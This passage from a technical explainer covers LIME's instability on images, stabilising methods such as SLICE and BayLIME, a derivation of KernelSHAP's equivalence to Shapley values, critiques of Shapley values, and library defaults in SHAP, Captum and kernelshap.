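The user sets the bandwidth and the number of masks, and different settings also produce different maps. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, studied these effects on tabular and text data. They created data with eight features and divided it into six regions, with three features determining the label in each region. They trained a random forest and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region, recording the three features it selected each time.

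LIME selected different features in different runs. It also tended to choose the features that separated the regions, even where other features determined the label locally. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the spread of the samples tenfold for one point, LIME detected the three local features. More samples at the original spread would have made the first answer more stable but no more local. The experiment doesn't carry over directly to images, because there LIME switches superpixels on and off instead of drawing nearby numerical values, but the distinction between noise and neighbourhood size still applies.

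### How much LIME's maps vary

Published results on LIME's stability differ widely, partly because they measure different things. *Inpainting Insights* ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images with fixed superpixels. For mean colour, it reported a Kendall's W of 0.889, where 1 means that every run produced the same ranking. This corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.88 between pairs of runs. However, the score covers only the ten superpixels with the largest average effects, which are the easiest to rank consistently.

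Telnoff and colleagues calculated the rank correlation over all the superpixels and got only 0.43 with quickshift on scanned documents. They also used different images, a black fill and a different kernel, so the choice of measure explains only part of the gap.

Bora, Terhörst and colleagues (2024), in *SLICE*, paid particular attention to changes of sign. When they explained one photograph of an Egyptian cat repeatedly, some of the superpixels that LIME ranked among the top five in favour of the class in one run counted against it in another. They quantified this with the sign entropy,

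$$H = -p_+ \log_2 p_+ - p_- \log_2 p_-,$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that a superpixel's coefficient is positive or negative. The entropy is 0 if the sign never changes and 1 if both signs are equally likely. Even a superpixel that is positive in 90% of runs has an entropy of 0.47.

Bora and colleagues' consistency score, which ranges from 0 to 1, multiplies one minus the average entropy by a measure of how well the rankings agree. A superpixel with no effect on the classifier should have a coefficient near zero, so its sign will change at random and its entropy will be close to 1. An image with many irrelevant superpixels therefore scores badly even if LIME always finds the important ones. The ranking measure, by contrast, places 80% of its direct weight on whether the same superpixel comes first, at the setting they chose.

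### Attempts to stabilise LIME

The simplest way to make the coefficients vary less is to draw more masks. *S-LIME* (2021) automates this with a statistical test that estimates how many masks LIME needs to select features reliably. Stratified sampling fixes how many masks come from each of several groups, so a run cannot miss a rare kind of mask by chance.

BayLIME instead combines the masks with prior knowledge about each coefficient. For a single coefficient, the result is a precision-weighted average of the prior guess and the estimate from the masks. If the guess is 0.2, the estimate is 0.4 and both are equally precise, the result is 0.3. If a new set of masks then changes the estimate by 0.1, the result changes by only 0.05. LIME's ridge penalty works the same way, with a prior guess of zero for every superpixel's coefficient.

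Bora and colleagues took BayLIME's prior guesses from Grad-CAM, which calculates attributions from a network's internal layers. Their method therefore can't explain a model from its outputs alone, as LIME can. An incorrect guess can also make a wrong answer more stable, because it biases every run in the same direction.

BayesLIME, which Slack and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses Bayesian regression mainly to report uncertainty. It gives an interval for each coefficient, so the user can see whether the coefficients of two superpixels differ by more than the noise.

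SLICE, the method that Bora and colleagues propose, changes both the superpixels and the fill. It has two parts:

- **Removing unstable superpixels.** SLICE resamples the table of masks and outputs 10,000 times and fits a ridge regression to each version. It drops every superpixel whose sign is uncertain, leaves it visible from then on, and repeats the process with the others.
- **Blurring instead of blacking out.** SLICE blurs the hidden superpixels and chooses the strength of the blur for which the linear surrogate fits best.

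Bora and colleagues compared SLICE with LIME and BayLIME on 100 photographs and two networks, InceptionV3 and ResNet50, with 20 runs for each combination. According to the supplement to *SLICE*, SLICE's median gain in the consistency score was 0.60 to 0.76 over LIME and 0.48 to 0.67 over BayLIME, depending on the dataset and network.

These are very large gains on a scale from 0 to 1, but part of the improvement follows from the design, because SLICE removes superpixels with uncertain signs and the score penalises uncertain signs. Most of the gain seems to come from the blur. SLICE's median advantage was 0.51 to 0.56 over a version without the blur, but only 0.01 to 0.22 over a version that kept the blur and skipped the removal step.

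SLICE's blur is very light, with a standard deviation of at most one pixel. Such a small change to the image usually has a small, nearly additive effect on the score, so there is little residual variation and the coefficients have little noise. But these coefficients measure the effect of slightly blurring each region, whereas LIME's measure the effect of removing it. SLICE may be more stable largely because the effect it measures is easier to estimate.

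Bora and colleagues also report that SLICE is more faithful to the classifier than LIME, based on tests that hide or reveal superpixels in order of importance. Their main test does this with blur, which favours SLICE because SLICE also uses blur in its own fit. Bandyopadhyay, Bindra and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of 'SLICE'*, repeated the work and added a third dataset. They confirmed that SLICE is more consistent than LIME but disputed that it is more faithful, because LIME's maps often overlapped more with the outlines of the objects. This overlap is not conclusive either, since a classifier may use the background or only a small part of the object.

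SLICE took 89 seconds per image on InceptionV3, compared with 19 for LIME. In 89 seconds, LIME could use more than four times as many masks, which would roughly halve its sampling noise. Comparing the two at equal running time would show how much SLICE improves on drawing more masks.

### When a stable coefficient is a poor summary

Even without sampling noise, LIME's explanation would have some error because it fits a linear surrogate to a nonlinear classifier. In an example from Sokol and Flach, InceptionV3 classified a photograph as "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 0.83. They divided the photograph into 11 superpixels, and LIME gave the two most important ones coefficients of about 0.41 and 0.33. When only the first was visible and the rest were replaced with mean colours, the probability was 0.77. Revealing the second raised it to 0.81, an increase of 0.04 rather than the 0.33 its coefficient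 predicts. LIME could eliminate the sampling noise here by querying all 2,048 possible masks, but no single coefficient could describe the second superpixel's effect both with and without the first.

Classifiers that respond differently to masking can also get the same coefficients. Suppose one classifier gives a score of 1 only if two superpixels are both visible, while another gives 1 if at least one of them is. If both are visible, hiding one lowers the first classifier's score to 0 but leaves the second's at 1. With equal weights, the regression still assigns each superpixel a coefficient of 0.5 for both classifiers. Only the intercepts differ, −0.25 for the first and 0.25 for the second, and an attribution map doesn't show the intercept.

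The surrogate's fit error is a warning sign in such cases. For both of these classifiers, the surrogate has an $R^2$ of 0.67 and every prediction is off by 0.25. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* likewise treats LIME's explanations as meaningful only if the surrogate approximates the model's predictions.

$R^2$ is easier to interpret alongside the typical error in the classifier's own units. If hiding superpixels barely changes the score, $R^2$ can be low even though the surrogate is never wrong by more than 0.01. Sokol and Flach measured the weighted squared error on 100 ImageNet photographs over all possible masks. For the top class, LIME's average was 0.034, or a typical error of about 0.19 in probability. They also tried a regression tree, which can represent interactions because it predicts the output through a series of yes-or-no questions about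 which superpixels are visible. Its average squared error was 0.007, or a typical error of about 0.08.

$R^2$ can also be misleadingly high if LIME calculates it on the masks it used for the fit. Even if the outputs were pure noise, 250 superpixels and 1,000 masks would give an average $R^2$ of 0.25. The adjusted $R^2$,

$$\bar R^2 = 1 - (1 - R^2)\,\frac{n - 1}{n - d - 1},$$

corrects for this. With 250 superpixels and 1,000 masks, an $R^2$ of 0.30 shrinks to 0.07. Testing the surrogate on new masks is a more direct check, at the cost of extra queries.

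This kind of overfitting may explain why Telnoff and colleagues got less stable maps but a higher $R^2$ with a finer grid around the text boxes. As the grid went from 10 by 10 to 30 by 10 cells, $R^2$ rose from 0.244 to 0.285. With more superpixels, the surrogate has more coefficients that can fit the noise in each set of masks.

A good fit and high stability don't guarantee a useful ranking. Telnoff and colleagues' partition into text boxes, with the rest of the page as one extra region, had the highest $R^2$ of the nine partitions (0.571) and a rank correlation of 0.875, yet it did poorly on insertion and deletion. Its surrogate was fitted mostly to pages with about half their regions blacked out, whereas the deletion test starts from the complete page, where the classifier may respond differently.

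## Why regression with the Shapley kernel gives Shapley values

LIME weights the masks by a plausible rule and uses whatever coefficients the regression returns. KernelSHAP instead starts with the Shapley value, a particular way of dividing the classifier's output among the superpixels, and uses the weights that make a regression return it.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 for games whose players can form coalitions. For an image, the players are the superpixels, and a coalition's payoff is the model's output when only its superpixels are visible.

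Start with everything hidden and reveal the superpixels one at a time. Each one changes the output by some amount, which is its contribution for that order. A superpixel's Shapley value is its average contribution over all $d!$ orders. The dog photograph has six:

| Order of revealing | Head | Body | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head, body, grass | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Head, grass, body | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
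| Grass, head, body | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Body, head, grass | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Body, grass, head | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Grass, body, head | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.55** | **0.25** | **0** |

Every row adds up to 0.8 because every order takes the output from 0.1 to 0.9, so the averages also add up to 0.8.

Many orders give the same contribution, since it depends only on which superpixels came before, not on how they were arranged. If the set $S$ came before superpixel $j$, there are $|S|!$ ways to arrange $S$ and $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange the superpixels that follow $j$. Grouping the orders by $S$ gives the subset formula:

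$$\phi_j = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\big(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big),$$

where $S$ runs over all subsets of the other superpixels. The second version amounts to averaging the contributions within each size of subset and then averaging the $d$ results. For the head, the averages are 0.4 with nothing else visible, 0.55 with one other superpixel visible and 0.7 with both, and their mean is 0.55. The Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight instead, so with many superpixels the middle sizes dominate it.

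### Three properties and a uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee justify the choice of Shapley values by three properties that they consider desirable in an additive explanation.

- **Local accuracy.** The intercept and the attributions add up to the classifier's score on the original input. LIME lacks this property, as the dog example showed.
- **Missingness.** A feature that is absent from the original input gets an attribution of zero. Every superpixel is present in the original image, so this property has no effect here.
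- **Consistency.** If the classifier changes so that a superpixel's contribution rises or stays the same, whatever else is visible, its attribution must not fall.

Consistency implies that if a superpixel makes the same contributions to two classifiers, it must get the same attribution for both. LIME violates this in the dog example. The grass contributes nothing to the score, just as it would contribute nothing to a constant score. The unpenalised fit would give the grass zero for a constant score, but it gives the grass 0.002 in the dog example.

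Lundberg and Lee proved that the only additive explanation with all three properties is the one whose attributions are the Shapley values. Most of this result comes from H. Peyton Young, who showed in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only way to divide a game's payoff among its players that satisfies symmetry and close counterparts of local accuracy and consistency. Symmetry means that two players who contribute the same amount to every coalition get the same share.

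Lundberg and Lee regard the symmetry condition as redundant in their setting, but the three properties as they state them do not imply it. For example, a method could always reveal the head first, then the body, then the grass, and credit each with its contribution. For the dog photograph, it would return 0.4, 0.4 and 0. These credits add up to 0.8, and raising a superpixel's contributions never lowers its credit, so the method has all three properties, but it does not return Shapley values. The theorem therefore needs symmetry as an explicit assumption. KernelSHAP's calculation is unaffected because its kernel treats all superpixels alike.

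The dog example shows why only one answer is possible once we include symmetry. We set the intercept to the classifier's output with every superpixel hidden, then build up the classifier's formula term by term.

1. Begin with the interaction alone, $0.3\,z_1z_2$. The grass contributes nothing, so consistency gives it the same attribution as in a constant classifier, where symmetry and local accuracy force every attribution to zero. Head and body are interchangeable, so they get 0.15 each.
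2. Add $0.4\,z_1$. The contributions of the body and the grass have not changed, so they keep 0.15 and 0. The total to divide is now 0.7, which leaves 0.55 for the head.
3. Add $0.1\,z_2$ and the constant 0.1. The head's contributions have not changed, so it keeps 0.55. The total is now 0.8, which leaves 0.25 for the body.

The same kind of argument works for any set of masked outputs.

### The Shapley kernel

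The subset formula is a difference between two weighted averages: the outputs with superpixel $j$ visible and the outputs with it hidden. Least squares also produces averages, so Lundberg and Lee thought it natural to look for weights that would make a regression reproduce the formula. The weights that do so are the Shapley kernel. A mask that keeps $k$ of $d$ superpixels gets

$$\pi_k = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)} .$$

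Replacing $k$ by $d-k$ leaves the kernel unchanged, because $\binom{d}{k}$ equals $\binom{d}{d-k}$ and the other two factors only swap places. Keeping one superpixel therefore has the same weight as hiding one. For 60 superpixels, the weights are:

| Superpixels kept | Masks of each size | Weight of one mask | Total weight of each size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 59 | 60 | 0.017 | 1 |
| 2 or 58 | 1,770 | 0.00029 | 0.51 |
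| 10 or 50 | $7.5\times10^{10}$ | $1.6\times10^{-12}$ | 0.12 |
| 30 | $1.2\times10^{17}$ | $5.5\times10^{-19}$ | 0.066 |

The weight of a single mask falls extremely fast as the number of superpixels it keeps approaches half, mostly because there are so many masks near that size. The total weight of all masks of each size falls much more slowly. Masks that keep between 24 and 36 superpixels have about 9% of the kernel's total finite weight but make up about 91% of the masks that LIME draws.

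*KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024), which extends the regression to interactions between features, uses a simpler form of the same kernel, proportional to $1/\binom{d-2}{k-1}$, that makes the choice of weights easier to understand. The regression can only tell two superpixels apart using masks that keep one and hide the other. For any pair, $\binom{d-2}{k-1}$ masks of size $k$ keep the first and hide the second. In the original scaling, $\pi_k = 1/\big(d\binom{d-2}{k-1}\big)$, so these masks have a total weight of $1/d$ at every size. Each size therefore counts equally in the comparison, as in the subset formula.

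### Infinite weights as exact constraints

At $k=0$ and $k=d$, the denominator of the kernel is zero and the weight is infinite. Any error on either of these masks, however small, would make the weighted sum of squares infinite. The surrogate must therefore match the classifier exactly on the fully hidden image and on the original:

$$b_0 = v(\mathbf 0), \qquad \sum_{j=1}^d b_j = v(\mathbf 1)-v(\mathbf 0).$$

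The intercept equals the model's output with every superpixel hidden, and the coefficients add up to the output for the full image minus the intercept. These two constraints guarantee local accuracy.

A computer cannot multiply by infinity, so an implementation has to treat these two masks differently. Lundberg and Lee suggest using the constraints to eliminate two of the unknowns before the fit. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) describes another option, which is to replace infinity with a large constant such as $10^6$. In the dog example, with the other weights unchanged, the surrogate then misses 0.1 and 0.9 by only about 0.0000001.

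### From the regression to the subset formula

What remains is to show that the constrained regression returns the Shapley values. Write $y(z) = v(z)-v(\mathbf 0)$ for the rise in output above the fully hidden image and $\Delta = v(\mathbf 1)-v(\mathbf 0)$ for the total rise. The intercept is already known, so the problem is to

$$\text{minimise}\quad \sum_{0<k<d}\pi_k\Big(y(z)-\sum_{i} b_i z_i\Big)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i b_i=\Delta,$$

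where the first sum covers every mask $z$ except the two at the ends, and $k$ is the number of superpixels that $z$ keeps.

Without the constraint, the weighted residuals over the masks that keep superpixel $j$ would sum to zero for every $j$. The constraint rules out changing one coefficient alone, because raising one means lowering others by the same amount. At the best fit, no such trade reduces the error. This requires the sums to be equal for all superpixels, but not necessarily zero. Their common value is the Lagrange multiplier, $\mu$:

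$$\sum_{z:\,z_j=1}\pi_k\Big(y(z)-\sum_i b_i z_i\Big)=\mu \quad\text{for every } j.$$

After multiplying out the bracket, the coefficient of each $b_i$ is the total weight of the masks that keep both $i$ and $j$. These totals form a $d$ by $d$ matrix. Since the kernel depends only on how many superpixels a mask keeps, the matrix has one value, $s$, on the diagonal and another, $t$, everywhere else. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) scales the weights to sum to 1 and shows that the diagonal value is then 1/2 for any number of features.

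Let $c_j$ be the weighted sum of $y$ over the masks that keep $j$. The equations become

$$s\,b_j + t\sum_{i\neq j} b_i = c_j-\mu .$$

By the constraint, the other coefficients add up to $\Delta-b_j$, so

$$(s-t)\,b_j = c_j - t\Delta-\mu .$$

Averaging this equation over all $d$ superpixels gives $(s-t)\Delta/d = \bar c - t\Delta-\mu$, where $\bar c$ is the mean of the $c_j$. Subtracting the average from the original equation removes the multiplier:

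$$b_j = \frac{\Delta}{d}+\frac{c_j-\bar c}{s-t}.$$

Each superpixel gets an equal share of the total, plus or minus an adjustment for how its visible outputs compare with everyone else's.

The difference $s-t$ is the total weight of the masks that keep $j$ and hide one other given superpixel. We saw from the simpler form of the kernel that these masks have total weight $1/d$ at each of the $d-1$ sizes, so $s-t=(d-1)/d$.

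The adjustment can also be written as a sum of comparisons, because $c_j-\bar c=\frac1d\sum_{i\neq j}(c_j-c_i)$. In each comparison, the masks that keep both superpixels cancel. What is left is the masks that keep $j$ and hide $i$, with a plus sign, and the masks that keep $i$ and hide $j$, with a minus sign. A mask of size $k$ that keeps $j$ appears once for each of the $d-k$ superpixels it hides. A mask of size $k$ that hides $j$ appears once for each of the $k$ superpixels it keeps. Their outputs therefore enter $b_j$ with the multipliers

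$$\frac{(d-k)\,\pi_k}{d-1}=\frac{1}{d\binom{d-1}{k-1}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\frac{k\,\pi_k}{d-1}=-\frac{1}{d\binom{d-1}{k}} .$$

These multipliers sum to zero at every size, so subtracting $v(\mathbf 0)$ from all the outputs changes nothing, and we can replace $y$ with $v$. The equal share $\Delta/d$ adds $1/d$ times the output on the original image and $-1/d$ times the output on the image with every superpixel hidden. The coefficients $1/d$ and $-1/d$ are the values of the same two expressions at $k=d$ and $k=0$.

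Finally, we pair each mask $S$ that hides $j$ with the mask $S\cup\{j\}$, which also reveals $j$. Because the second mask keeps one more superpixel, the two multipliers have the same size, $1/\big(d\binom{d-1}{|S|}\big)$, but the multiplier is negative for $S$ and positive for $S\cup\{j\}$. Adding up the pairs gives the subset formula. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) presents the same proof in matrix notation.

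Charnes and colleagues published this connection between regression and Shapley values in 1988. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge in a footnote that they discovered an equivalent formulation in econometrics while preparing their paper. According to *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016), Charnes and colleagues solved the constrained problem for any positive weights that depend only on coalition size, and obtained the Shapley value as a special case. In the derivation above, the formula with $\Delta/d$ holds for all such weights, and only the steps after it need the Shapley kernel.

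Those last steps are needed because the two constraints alone do not produce Shapley values. Suppose a classifier scores 1 if three particular superpixels are all visible and 0 otherwise, so a fourth superpixel never affects the score. With the same constraints but equal weights on the intermediate masks, the regression gives 0.3125 to each of the three and 0.0625 to the fourth. The coefficients add up to 1, as required, but the fourth superpixel should get no credit. With the Shapley kernel, the regression gives 1/3 to each of the three and 0 to the fourth.

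### Solving the dog example

With three superpixels, the six masks that keep one or two of them all have the same weight, $2/(3\times1\times2)=1/3$. The fully hidden image fixes the intercept at 0.1, and the coefficients must add up to 0.8.

Each superpixel is visible in three of the six masks, which gives a diagonal value of 1, and each pair is visible together in one, which gives an off-diagonal value of 1/3. The right-hand sides use the outputs minus 0.1:

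$$
\begin{aligned}
c_1 &= \tfrac13(0.4+0.8+0.4)=0.533\\
c_2 &= \tfrac13(0.1+0.8+0.1)=0.333\\
c_3 &= \tfrac13(0+0.4+0.1)=0.167
\end{aligned}
$$

Without the second constraint, $\mu$ would be zero and the equations would give 0.49 for the head, 0.19 for the body and −0.06 for the grass. These add up to 0.62, which is 0.18 too little. The constraint makes up the shortfall, and because the matrix treats all three superpixels alike, each gets an extra 0.06. The multiplier is −0.1, and the result is

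$$b_1=0.55,\qquad b_2=0.25,\qquad b_3=0 .$$

With the intercept of 0.1, they sum to 0.9.

The surrogate is exact on only four of the eight masks. It predicts 0.65 instead of 0.5 when the head is visible without the body, and 0.35 instead of 0.2 when the body is visible without the head. KernelSHAP's exactness on the original image therefore does not show how well the surrogate fits the masked versions.

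The coefficients match those of LIME with equally weighted masks because the only interaction is between two superpixels, and both the Shapley and the Banzhaf value assign half of such an interaction to each superpixel.

### What the theorem assumes

The equivalence requires the model's outputs for all $2^d$ masks. With 60 superpixels there are more than $10^{18}$, so KernelSHAP has to estimate the regression from a sample. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) note in *Shapley Values* that exact computation takes equally much work with the regression, the orderings or the subset formula. Local accuracy still holds with a sample, because enforcing the two constraints requires only the outputs with every superpixel masked and with none masked. The attributions can therefore add up to the correct total while individual values are still far from the Shapley values.

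The theorem also requires a regression without a penalty. If the dog example's regression keeps both constraints but adds a ridge penalty of 1, the coefficients become 0.38, 0.26 and 0.16. Because they must still add up to 0.8, the penalty pulls each one towards an equal share, 0.267, instead of towards zero, so the irrelevant grass gets a substantial attribution.

Nor does the theorem say anything about whether the masked outputs are sensible, because the proof works for any list of $2^d$ numbers.

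It also takes the list of players as given. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that adding an exact copy of a feature can change the attributions of all the others, even if the model's predictions on real data stay the same. Splitting a superpixel can have the same effect. Suppose a partition cuts the dog's body in two, and an inpainting network can reconstruct the whole body from either half. The head then comes after at least one of the halves in two thirds of the orders, whereas it came after the undivided body in only half of them, so its Shapley value rises from 0.55 to 0.60. The two halves get 0.10 each, for a total of 0.20, while the undivided body received 0.25.

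### Do the axioms answer the user's question?

Kumar and colleagues argue that mathematical uniqueness does not make Shapley values a good measure of importance. They partly object to additivity, one of Shapley's original axioms, which requires each player's value in the sum of two games to equal the sum of its values in each game. They cite the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who considered this axiom much less innocuous than the others. Without it, the total could be divided in other ways, such as giving nothing to players who never contribute and equal shares to everyone else. Under that rule, the dog's head and body would get 0.4 each.

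Young's theorem is a partial answer, because it replaces additivity with consistency. The equal division is not consistent, because if the head's effect increased, the body's share would rise too, even though the body's own contributions had not changed. Someone who rejects additivity therefore still has to explain why consistency is unreasonable.

A second example from Kumar and colleagues is harder to dismiss because it concerns the Shapley values themselves. In it, a model multiplies features that are independent and average zero. If any feature is unknown, the expected output is zero, so the features share the output equally whatever their values. With two features of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 0.5. This is a defensible division of credit, since neither feature produces anything without the other. But it doesn't show that one value is a hundred times the other, or that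 changing each by the same amount would have very different effects.

The broader objection is that Shapley values usually don't measure what people want to know. People often ask what would happen if a region of an image were not there. Hiding the dog's body lowers the score by 0.4, from 0.9 to 0.5, but the body's Shapley value is 0.25 because it also averages in the body's smaller effect when the head is hidden.

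People also often ask how to change the outcome. Kumar and colleagues use a model with one input, $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. At $x=1$ the score is 2 and the average score is 0, so the input gets an attribution of +2. A score of 2 is the maximum, so any change to $x$ would lower it, although someone might conclude from the positive attribution that a larger $x$ would raise it.

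*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it appears in at least one rule that guarantees the prediction and has no unnecessary conditions. It proves that for some functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, irrelevant features get larger Shapley values than relevant ones. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that this happens partly because Shapley values average over sets of features that an explanation ought to ignore.

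Shapley values can give credit to a region even if hiding it from the full image would not change the score. Suppose the "dog" score is 1 whenever the head is visible, 0.9 with only the body visible, and 0 with neither. The body changes nothing once the head is visible, yet the Shapley values are 0.55 for the head and 0.45 for the body. The 0.45 would mislead someone looking for the minimum evidence behind the prediction, but it would be useful for learning whether the classifier can recognise a dog's body.

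There is some evidence that Shapley values match people's intuitions about credit. Lundberg and Lee described simple models to online participants and asked them to divide the output among the inputs. In one story, three men answered five, four and zero questions correctly, and together they earned \$5 because the highest score was five. The Shapley values are \$3, \$2 and \$0. The most common answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with LIME or DeepLIFT, an attribution method for neural networks.

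The two groups had only 30 and 52 participants, and dividing a few dollars is much easier than checking an image classifier. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a model's predictions were correct. The two results are compatible, because a division of credit can seem fair without helping people spot the model's mistakes.

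The best reply to the broader objection is to state exactly what Shapley values explain. Kumar and colleagues offer one reading, that they explain why the output is $f(x)$ rather than the average output. With a fixed fill, they instead explain why the classifier gives the photograph 0.9 and the fully hidden image 0.1, and the attributions divide that difference of 0.8. Kumar and colleagues object that the average may be a comparison nobody had in mind. A grey or blurred rectangle is an equally odd alternative to a photograph of a dog.

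Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that, for attribution methods in general, which of two methods is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers, and that an attribution has meaning only relative to its assumptions. Requiring local accuracy is one such preference. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, treat the Shapley value as one of a large family of weighted averages of contributions, most of which do not have to add up to the total.

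This defence is sound, but it requires dropping the claim that every additive explanation should use Shapley values. A user who needs to account for the whole 0.8 has a good reason to choose them, but hiding the dog's body and querying the classifier once is enough to find out how much the score depends on it.

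## How KernelSHAP chooses masks and solves the regression

The regression with the Shapley kernel is guaranteed to give exact Shapley values for any classifier only if it includes every mask. The SHAP library's default budget covers every mask for images with up to 11 superpixels (11 superpixels have 2,046 masks, excluding the fully hidden image and the original). With 60 superpixels, KernelSHAP has to fit the regression to a few thousand chosen masks.

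### Where the weight lies

Multiplying the Shapley kernel by $\binom{d}{k}$, the number of masks that keep $k$ superpixels, cancels the kernel's binomial coefficient, so all the masks of size $k$ together have the weight

$$W_k = \frac{d-1}{k(d-k)} .$$

For 60 superpixels, the weights of sizes 1 to 59 add up to 9.17.

| Superpixels kept | Number of masks | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
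| 1 or 59 | 120 | 21.8% |
| 2 or 58 | 3,540 | 11.1% |
| 3 or 57 | 68,440 | 7.5% |

The 120 masks that keep or hide a single superpixel cover more than a fifth of the weight. Masks that keep or hide exactly two superpixels need about thirty times as many queries and cover half as much weight.

### What the SHAP library does

The SHAP library sets the default budget at $2d + 2{,}048$ masks for $d$ superpixels, or 2,168 masks for 60 superpixels. There are $2d$ masks that keep or hide exactly one superpixel, which leaves 2,048 for all the other sizes. The library also runs the model on the original image and the fully hidden one.

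1. **Complete the outermost sizes.** Starting with sizes 1 and $d-1$ and working inwards, it includes every mask of a size if random sampling would be expected to draw at least that many masks of that size anyway.
2. **Sample the rest in pairs.** It draws a size in proportion to $W_k$, picks that many superpixels at random, and adds both the mask and its complement, which keeps exactly the superpixels that the mask hides.
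3. **Reweight.** The complete sizes keep their share of the kernel's weight, and the sampled masks divide the remainder.
4. **Eliminate one coefficient**, so that the attributions have to add up to the right total.
5. **Solve** the remaining weighted least-squares problem.

With 60 superpixels, random sampling would draw about 473 masks from sizes 1 and 59. Only 120 such masks exist, so the library includes them all. That leaves 2,048 masks in the budget, and only about 290 of them would come from sizes 2 and 58. Those sizes have 3,540 masks, so the library samples from them. Including every one would take a total budget of about 25,000 masks.

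After reweighting, each of the 120 masks has 0.18% of the total weight and each sampled mask has about 0.04%. If the same mask is drawn twice, the library increases its weight instead of querying the classifier again. Sampled masks all start with the same weight because the sampling has already applied the kernel. The kernel gives a mask that keeps 2 superpixels about $5\times10^{14}$ times the weight of one that keeps 30, and the sampling is that many times more likely to draw it. Multiplying by the kernel again would count it twice.

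To eliminate a coefficient, let $\Delta$ be the original image's output minus the fully hidden image's. The last coefficient must equal $\Delta$ minus all the others. Substituting this into the surrogate leaves a regression with $d-1$ unknowns and no constraint:

$$v(z) - v(\mathbf 0) - z_d\,\Delta \;\approx\; \sum_{j=1}^{d-1} b_j\,(z_j - z_d) .$$

In the dog example, $\Delta$ is 0.8, and eliminating the grass leaves the head and the body. The six masks between the extremes have equal weight, and the equations are

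$$4b_1 + 2b_2 = 2.7, \qquad 2b_1 + 4b_2 = 2.1 .$$

The solution is 0.55 for the head and 0.25 for the body, which leaves $0.8 - 0.55 - 0.25 = 0$ for the grass. Eliminating the head or the body instead would give the same three numbers.

The budget is the number of masks, and each mask takes one query per background image. If the user supplies 100 background images as the fill, the default budget of 2,168 masks for 60 superpixels takes 216,800 queries.

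The SHAP library's general *Explainer* class chooses among other algorithms, so users who want KernelSHAP have to call *KernelExplainer* by name.

### The selection step that zeroes most superpixels

Before step 4, the SHAP library can restrict the regression to a subset of the superpixels. It selects them with an L1 penalty, as LIME's Lasso option does, and then refits their coefficients without the penalty. Since version 0.47.0, the default has been "num_features(10)", which keeps ten superpixels. In a partition of 60, the other 50 get an attribution of exactly zero.

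The ten selected superpixels are also credited with the contributions of the dropped ones, because their attributions must still add up to $\Delta$. Suppose a classifier's score is additive, with ten superpixels that contribute 0.04 each and fifty that contribute 0.004 each, for a total of 0.6. If the selection finds the right ten, each gets about 0.06, 50% more than it contributes.

This default applies even when sampling is unnecessary. With 11 superpixels, the library queries every mask and could return the exact Shapley values, but it still drops one superpixel.

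Earlier versions used the setting "auto", which skips the selection if the library has evaluated at least 20% of the possible masks. Otherwise, it chooses how many superpixels to keep by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that favours a good fit and penalizes each coefficient. With the default number of masks, the selection applies to images with at least 14 superpixels. Different versions of the library can therefore produce maps with different numbers of coloured regions for the same photograph.

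Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, the documentation for the Python library Alibi, which builds on SHAP, still lists "auto" as the default and states that 0 or False turns feature selection off. Turning it off is usually better for images, because a zero on the map then means that the estimate is close to zero, rather than that the superpixel ranked eleventh and was dropped.

### Captum and other libraries

Captum, an interpretability library for the PyTorch framework, implements KernelSHAP quite differently. It draws a size in proportion to $W_k$ and then a random mask of that size, without completing any sizes or pairing any masks. Every sampled mask has a weight of 1. The original image and the fully hidden one each get a weight of 1,000,000, which stands in for infinity. (A demonstration notebook for SHAP does the same with 10,000.)

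Captum doesn't work through every mask that keeps the fewest or the most superpixels, so it wastes queries on repeated masks. In a run of 2,000 queries for 60 superpixels, about 436 would use one of the 120 masks that keep or hide a single superpixel.

The larger problem is that Captum uses only 25 masks by default, though its description of the setting says 50. Two of the 25 are the original and the fully hidden image, which leaves 23 masks to separate the effects of 60 superpixels. Infinitely many sets of coefficients fit this data perfectly, and the regression routine that Captum calls returns the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. If a single superpixel determines the whole score, this solution gives it only about 40% of the credit on average and scatters the other 60% over the 59 superpixels that have no effect. The user can't detect this error by checking the fit or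 the sum of the attributions, because the fit is perfect and the attributions add up to the correct total.

The R package kernelshap follows SHAP more closely. According to its documentation, *Kernel SHAP*, it computes exact values for up to eight features. With more features, it uses every mask of the outermost sizes and samples the rest in pairs, as SHAP does. Unlike SHAP, it repeats the sampling until the results are precise enough. The documentation says that sizes 1 and $d-1$ cover at least 75% of the kernel's weight. By the formula for $W_k$, they cover only 41% with nine features and 22% with 60, so on images sampling has to cover much more of the weight than the documentation suggests.

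| Library | Default number of masks for 60 superpixels | Default selection |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 2,168 | Keeps 10 superpixels |
| Alibi | 2,168 | By AIC |
| kernelshap (R) | Up to about 12,000 | None |
| Captum | 25 | None |

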